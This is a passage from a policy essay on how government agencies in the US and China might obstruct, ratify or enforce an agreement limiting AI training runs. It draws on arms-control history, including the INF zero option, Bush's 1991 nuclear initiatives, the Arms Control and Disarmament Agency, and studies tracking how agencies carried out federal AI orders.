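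This is good evidence that military secrecy need not prevent inspections. It is weaker evidence that the chip methods will work, and Daley calls it conjecture that they would be reliable against a hostile state. He wants both sides to test them before their negotiating positions harden. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades.

### The case against the agreement

An agency might also oppose the agreement because it is a bad one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because it expects to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down.

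Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.) They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record of compliance. They add that arms control kept the side that complied from learning about the weapons it covered. They would rather deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

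The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their fear of cheating. Better coordination among American agencies will not stop a government that signs a treaty while building what the treaty forbids. Lamberth and Scharre think some limits on military AI are feasible, but they also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and advanced AI is very valuable.

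Their argument about slowing down applies much less to this agreement, which lets both countries keep training. They also go too far in claiming that American institutions prevented any cheating, since CIA chemists kept a banned toxin. Their alternative has some of the same practical problems as a treaty, and they admit that existing export controls leak. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with misleading American suppliers about where servers with restricted chips were going, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the American government could trace chips well enough to deny them to China, the same records would help to verify an agreement. Still, the American government can impose export controls without Beijing's permission, which it would need for inspections in China.

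An intelligence chief who accepts their argument should make it before the president signs. Better inspections would probably not change his mind, because he objects to China's aims as well as to the difficulty of checking compliance.

### Ratification

If the president submits the agreement as a treaty, 34 senators can defeat it. Members of the Joint Chiefs can try to influence them without waiting for a hearing, because American law lets a member make recommendations to Congress after informing the defence secretary. In 1963 the Chiefs read the Senate a statement against a full nuclear test ban while Kennedy was preparing to negotiate one. Company executives and laboratory scientists can also testify. Senators considering a training agreement would probably ask the head of the NSA whether China could hide a training run, and a truthful answer of "possibly" might be enough to lose the vote.

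A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but would still need legal power over American companies. Biden drew some of that power from the Defense Production Act of 1950. His October 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Beijing would have reason to doubt an American promise that rested on such an order, so it might insist on a treaty or a law.

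In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that Xi supports. The PLA and the security ministries would therefore have to object while officials were still drafting the text, and outsiders would probably never see them do it.

### Carrying it out

Someone in Washington has to receive and check the declarations. CAISI has the specialists but little money and no power to demand information. An agency that disliked the agreement could obstruct it without refusing to carry it out, by keeping the checking office small or by holding each American declaration for security review until it was late.

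Company staff would have to predict how large a training run will become. A research team might plan for 9 × 10²⁴ operations, then continue past the threshold because the results were good. To outsiders, an honest overrun would look like an evasion. The agreement could require a declaration at half the threshold, which would give monitors time to ask questions but would expose more ordinary research. A product division could also argue that further training of an old model is an update that needs no declaration. OpenAI reinterpreted its 20 percent pledge in much the same way after failing to deliver the chips.

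Enforcement in China could fail even if Xi wanted it to succeed. Several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none has the independence to challenge a company or project that senior officials favour. Regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, strictly for a few months and loosely afterwards. Much of the daily enforcement would fall to provincial and city governments, whose leaders advance their careers by attracting investment. A city that had spent heavily on a data centre would have little reason to report that the centre's most important tenant had trained an undeclared model.

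Local officials have behaved this way with air pollution rules. During the national clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. In 2018 a court convicted the former environmental chief of Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, and 15 others of tampering with six national monitoring stations about 100 times in one year. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

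Those teams also show that the central government can enforce a rule when it pays attention. International inspectors already visit some civilian nuclear sites in China, so foreign monitoring has a precedent there. There are far fewer large clusters than factory chimneys, and Beijing could put inspectors in each cluster. But a threshold of 10²⁵ would bring in many smaller sites, and Beijing would have to rely more on local officials as the number of sites grew.

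If a city government hid a training run, the central government might unknowingly pass on a false declaration. American intelligence agencies could discover the run but have no way to tell who had known about it. Officials in Washington who had opposed the agreement would say that China had cheated, and the Chinese foreign ministry might not know enough to answer them.

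## How leaders have got agreements past internal opposition

Agencies could obstruct a limit on AI training at every stage, but such opposition does not always succeed. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that grew out of a proposal his own Defense Department may have expected the Soviets to refuse. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons by order, without a treaty. From 1961 to 1999 the United States also had an agency whose main job was to argue for arms control inside the government.

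### The zero option, 1981–1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could strike anywhere in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from late 1983, while the United States tried to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles in what became the intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) talks. *Tainted Victory*, a National War College paper (Mclean 1992), notes that the Pentagon was already developing both missiles NATO chose, a cruise missile and the Pershing II ballistic missile.

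Reagan's officials disagreed about what to propose. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who openly doubted that treaties could make the world safer, favoured the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told Reagan that the Soviets would not accept this. He also thought it would do harm even if they did, because Europeans would doubt that the United States would still defend them. The State Department preferred equal limits above zero.

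The Joint Chiefs at first leaned towards the State Department's version. Perle then threatened to reopen the question of limiting aircraft, which the Chiefs badly wanted to keep out of the talks, and they switched their support to the zero option. Reagan announced it on 18 November 1981.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Pentagon wanted the Soviets to refuse. Thomas Graham, then a senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the administration chose the proposal to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed", according to a Boston Review article drawing on interviews with Reagan's officials. Others denied it. Perle recalled having trouble selling the idea to Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". If so, Weinberger took the offer seriously only because he wanted the American missiles in Europe.

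Graham and Perle gave these accounts after the Soviets had accepted the zero option, when Perle had good reason to say he had meant it. Richard Burt, who handled the issue at the State Department, had earlier called the negotiation "a sham, but a justifiable, indeed an unavoidable and vital sham", needed to hold the alliance together. Mclean quotes the remark from a book the journalist Strobe Talbott published in 1984, after the talks had collapsed. But Burt had opposed the zero option, so he was hardly an impartial witness to Perle's motives.

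Reagan probably meant the proposal seriously. In January 1986 he welcomed a Soviet plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, to the dismay of his national security officials. So the Pentagon may have given him the proposal for its propaganda value, while he was willing to carry it out.

Paul Nitze, the chief negotiator, tried a different deal in the summer of 1982. On a walk in the woods, he and his Soviet counterpart agreed to recommend 75 missile launchers each in Europe and no Pershing IIs. Afterwards Nitze telephoned only one senior official, his friend Eugene Rostow, who ran the arms control agency. Perle argued successfully against the deal in Washington, Burt also disliked it, and Moscow did not support it either.

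In March 1983 Reagan set the zero option aside and offered equal limits. The Soviets walked out that November, when the first American missiles arrived. By the time they returned to the talks in March 1985, the State Department had taken charge. George Shultz, Haig's successor, got on much better with the White House. He had moved Nitze into an office near his own and put Nitze's former deputy in charge of the delegation, so the negotiators now reported to Shultz.

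In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to separate the missile talks from the dispute over Reagan's missile defence programme. Shultz thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to back away now from eliminating the missiles. The British and West German governments disliked the idea, and Margaret Thatcher later admitted that she had supported the zero option only "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". Washington pressed them to agree. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

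Boston Review gives most of the credit to antinuclear protesters, whose pressure on Congress and allied governments forced Reagan to negotiate seriously. That pressure helps explain why he restrained the hardliners, but there would have been no treaty without Gorbachev. Nixon's 1970 offer to ban MIRVs was probably also designed to fail, and it did, so a leader can't count on the other side to accept such an offer.

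Mclean judged the outcome positive on the whole but the process far from ideal. The treaty removed American weapons that had seemed essential against larger Soviet conventional forces. He thought equal limits would have been better for deterrence, though the end of the Cold War had made the question almost moot. He also thought the State Department should have warned that the Soviets might accept the zero option instead of insisting that they would not. Because almost everyone had assumed the Soviets would refuse, the government had spent little effort on deciding whether it wanted the zero option.

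### Bush's orders of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* recounts that a small group of senior officials prepared the package in about three weeks. By comparison, START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, was signed that July, nine years after talks began.

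Bush was in a hurry because a failed coup in Moscow in August had raised doubts about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied with similar promises on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

An earlier attempt to give up some of these weapons had met resistance. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought nuclear artillery was a waste of money, but the Army and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, opposed getting rid of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. By September 1991, Cheney and the Chiefs were willing to go along with Bush.

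The Chiefs had less to protect by then. Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, so a short-range shell fired from western Germany would have landed elsewhere in the same allied country. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that a president can act quickly once his military no longer values a weapon, but weaker evidence of what he could do if the Chiefs were determined to keep it.

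Acting by order still helped because the Senate had no vote, so an opponent in the Pentagon could not appeal to the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. There were also no long negotiations for opponents to slow down. The two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, which NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, calls the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

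But the promises were not legally binding, and neither side could verify what the other did. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out, according to a document excerpted by the Center for History and New Media. The Washington Times (2020) later reported an American government finding that Russia no longer felt bound by its promise to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces. Without inspections, other countries had no good way to check the American accusation or Russia's stockpile.

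Bush may still have been right to skip verification. The Soviet Union broke up three months after his speech, so a treaty that took even a year to negotiate would have come too late for Gorbachev to sign. Treaties don't prevent disputes either. The United States later withdrew from the INF treaty over a Russian cruise missile, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* describes. But in the long run, the informal promises left each side knowing less about the other's weapons than it would have learned from inspections.

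### An agency with the president's ear

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, at John F. Kennedy's request. By law its director advised the president. The agency took in the State Department diplomats who favoured a test ban and hired scientists, which the State Department lacked.

In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, James Goodby, who was on the agency's staff, describes its work on the test ban. In the summer of 1962 the agency drafted a full test ban treaty and a limited one, and Moscow rejected both that August. Senior officials spent most of their time on inspections under the full ban, and the limited draft went through without much discussion. When Nikita Khrushchev changed his mind about a limited ban in July 1963, the negotiators in Moscow could start from a finished text and needed only ten days.

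The agency also helped get those negotiators sent. In March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a new approach to Khrushchev. The State Department was suspicious, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, cared more about a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons. On 10 April the agency sent the White House a draft letter to Khrushchev, written by Goodby, that kept the test ban separate from Rusk's declaration and almost dropped Macmillan's idea of a summit. Kennedy used parts of it the next day when he negotiated the wording with Macmillan by telephone. Rusk got his declaration back into the final letter, but the letter still proposed sending envoys to discuss a test ban, and Khrushchev accepted.

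Goodby thinks that without the agency Kennedy would probably have put off the main decisions until a second term. Goodby wrote the letter himself, so he may overrate its importance, and he credits Macmillan's pressure with much the same effect. Kennedy also already wanted a test ban. The agency has a stronger claim to credit for having the text ready. Few officials in 1962 expected Moscow to accept a limited ban, so a department with other priorities might not have bothered to draft one.

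The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's influence depended on whether the president wanted its advice. The Pentagon distrusted it under Lyndon Johnson, and the Nixon White House purged it after SALT I. Reagan's aides chose Rostow to run it partly as a check on Haig. Rostow had founded a group that led the opposition to arms control under Carter. After Nitze's "walk in the woods", the White House had Rostow dismissed and replaced him with Kenneth Adelman, an ally of the Defense Department. By 1985 Shultz was working around the agency.

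Goodby believes that people who wanted to subvert the agency's purpose sometimes took control of it. He adds that a small agency offers its staff few career paths and can make it unclear who is in charge of foreign policy. But the agency also led larger departments to set up their own arms control offices, partly to compete with it.

John Holum returned to government in 1993 to revive the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and four years later helped negotiate its merger into the State Department, as he recalled in the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland's *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001). The agency closed on 1 April 1999. A department can neglect arms control without opposing it. Ifft's *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* suggests that staff turnover and slow appointments may explain why preparation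 for nuclear negotiations has recently suffered.

### Deadlines and public tracking

A leader can also give agencies tasks with deadlines and let outsiders see whether the agencies have done them. The United States tried this with three measures on AI: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out the 45 requirements in these measures.

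The researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the tasks. In their detailed count, about 27 percent were implemented, 16 percent were not implemented by the deadline, and the status of 58 percent was unknown. (One table in the paper swaps the headings for the first two figures.) Some tasks were completed very late. For example, the White House budget office issued guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after its deadline.

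The study also covered two duties that applied to many agencies. Only five of 41 had published a plan for regulating AI, and the Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had not published the required list of their uses.

If a requirement has not been verified as met, that is not evidence that the agency opposed it. The agency may have done the work without publishing it, or may not have known that the rule applied. The orders did not say clearly which agencies they covered, and their definition of AI was broad. The border agency, for example, left its facial recognition system off the list, but it was plainly not trying to keep the system secret, since it had a public website about it.

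Lawrence and colleagues think the main causes were vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, but they do not rule out weaker incentives. Donald Trump signed the 2020 order after losing that year's election, so agencies may have doubted that it would last. Agencies may also have focused more on rules that could bring them money. The weather and oceans agency listed 36 uses of AI, which may have helped it argue for more funding.

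Deadlines alone had little effect. Agencies carried out the executive orders' dated tasks more often than the undated ones, but they missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. Publicity may have had more effect. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list or an explanation. The White House budget office closely supervises the finances of nearly all the agencies that responded, so pressure from the White House may also have helped.

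Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained 150 requirements. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that, of the tasks the White House said were complete, researchers could confirm 11 of the 21 due within 90 days (52 percent) and 49 of the 69 due within 180 days (71 percent). These rates are much higher than those of 2022, but they leave out any tasks the White House had not claimed to have finished. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

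The lists of AI uses survived the change of president. By 2025 they contained more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, according to Digital Government Hub's (2026) summary of a Brookings study. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people when AI was used and let them opt out, and that its 2025 replacement dropped both duties but kept the lists. They warn that lists and dated plans may win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision.

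### What each method costs

| Method | Example | What the leader gains | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small secret circle | Bush's preparations in 1991 | Speed, and little time for opponents to organise | Excluded experts find errors late, and excluded officials feel no duty to defend the result |
| Side payments | The safeguards that won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963 | Support from people the Senate trusts | More money for the activity the agreement was meant to restrain |
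| Orders that need no ratification | Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons | No Senate vote | The next president can reverse them, and they do not bind the other side |
| Dedicated agency | The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Prepared texts and independent advice | Larger departments can isolate it, and a hostile president can take it over |
| Deadlines and public tracking | The federal AI requirements | Early warning that work is not getting done | Agencies may complete the paperwork without doing the work, and secret programmes escape |

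A secret circle works better if it includes the people who will have to carry out the decision, as Bush's did with Cheney and Powell. Nitze consulted only Rostow, who had little influence, so hardly anyone in Washington had a reason to fight for his deal. Henry Kissinger's back channel produced an agreement but confused his own negotiators. In AI negotiations, the experts left out would include the company researchers who know whether a proposed training threshold would cover their models.

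Side payments suit opponents who fear losing money, staff or work. Kennedy could satisfy the weapons laboratories by promising more underground tests, but a larger budget will not change the mind of an intelligence chief who believes China will cheat. Perle instead used a threat to change the Chiefs' position on the zero option. He didn't have to concede anything, but a leader can do the same only if the opponent has something else to lose.

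Orders work best when they require the armed forces to stop doing something or remove something visible. Bush could fairly easily check whether the Navy had taken nuclear weapons off its ships. Under the AI orders, agencies were supposed to build new skills and write plans, and they could put off that work without refusing to do it. A president could order the Pentagon to declare its own large training runs, but would need legal authority to make private companies do the same.

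A new agency for AI agreements would need both technical staff and access to the president. CAISI has the staff but lacks the access. The new agency would be easiest to create while a president is interested, as Kennedy was, but later presidents who might not be interested could still dismiss its director.

Public tracking is cheap and would help with the civilian parts of an AI agreement, but it would miss many of the places where a violation would matter most. The 2020 order exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing their uses of AI, and an agreement on training would probably let them keep some details secret too. Inspectors with security clearances could check the secret programmes and report to Congress in private, but they would need the right to see an agency's records without asking its permission first.
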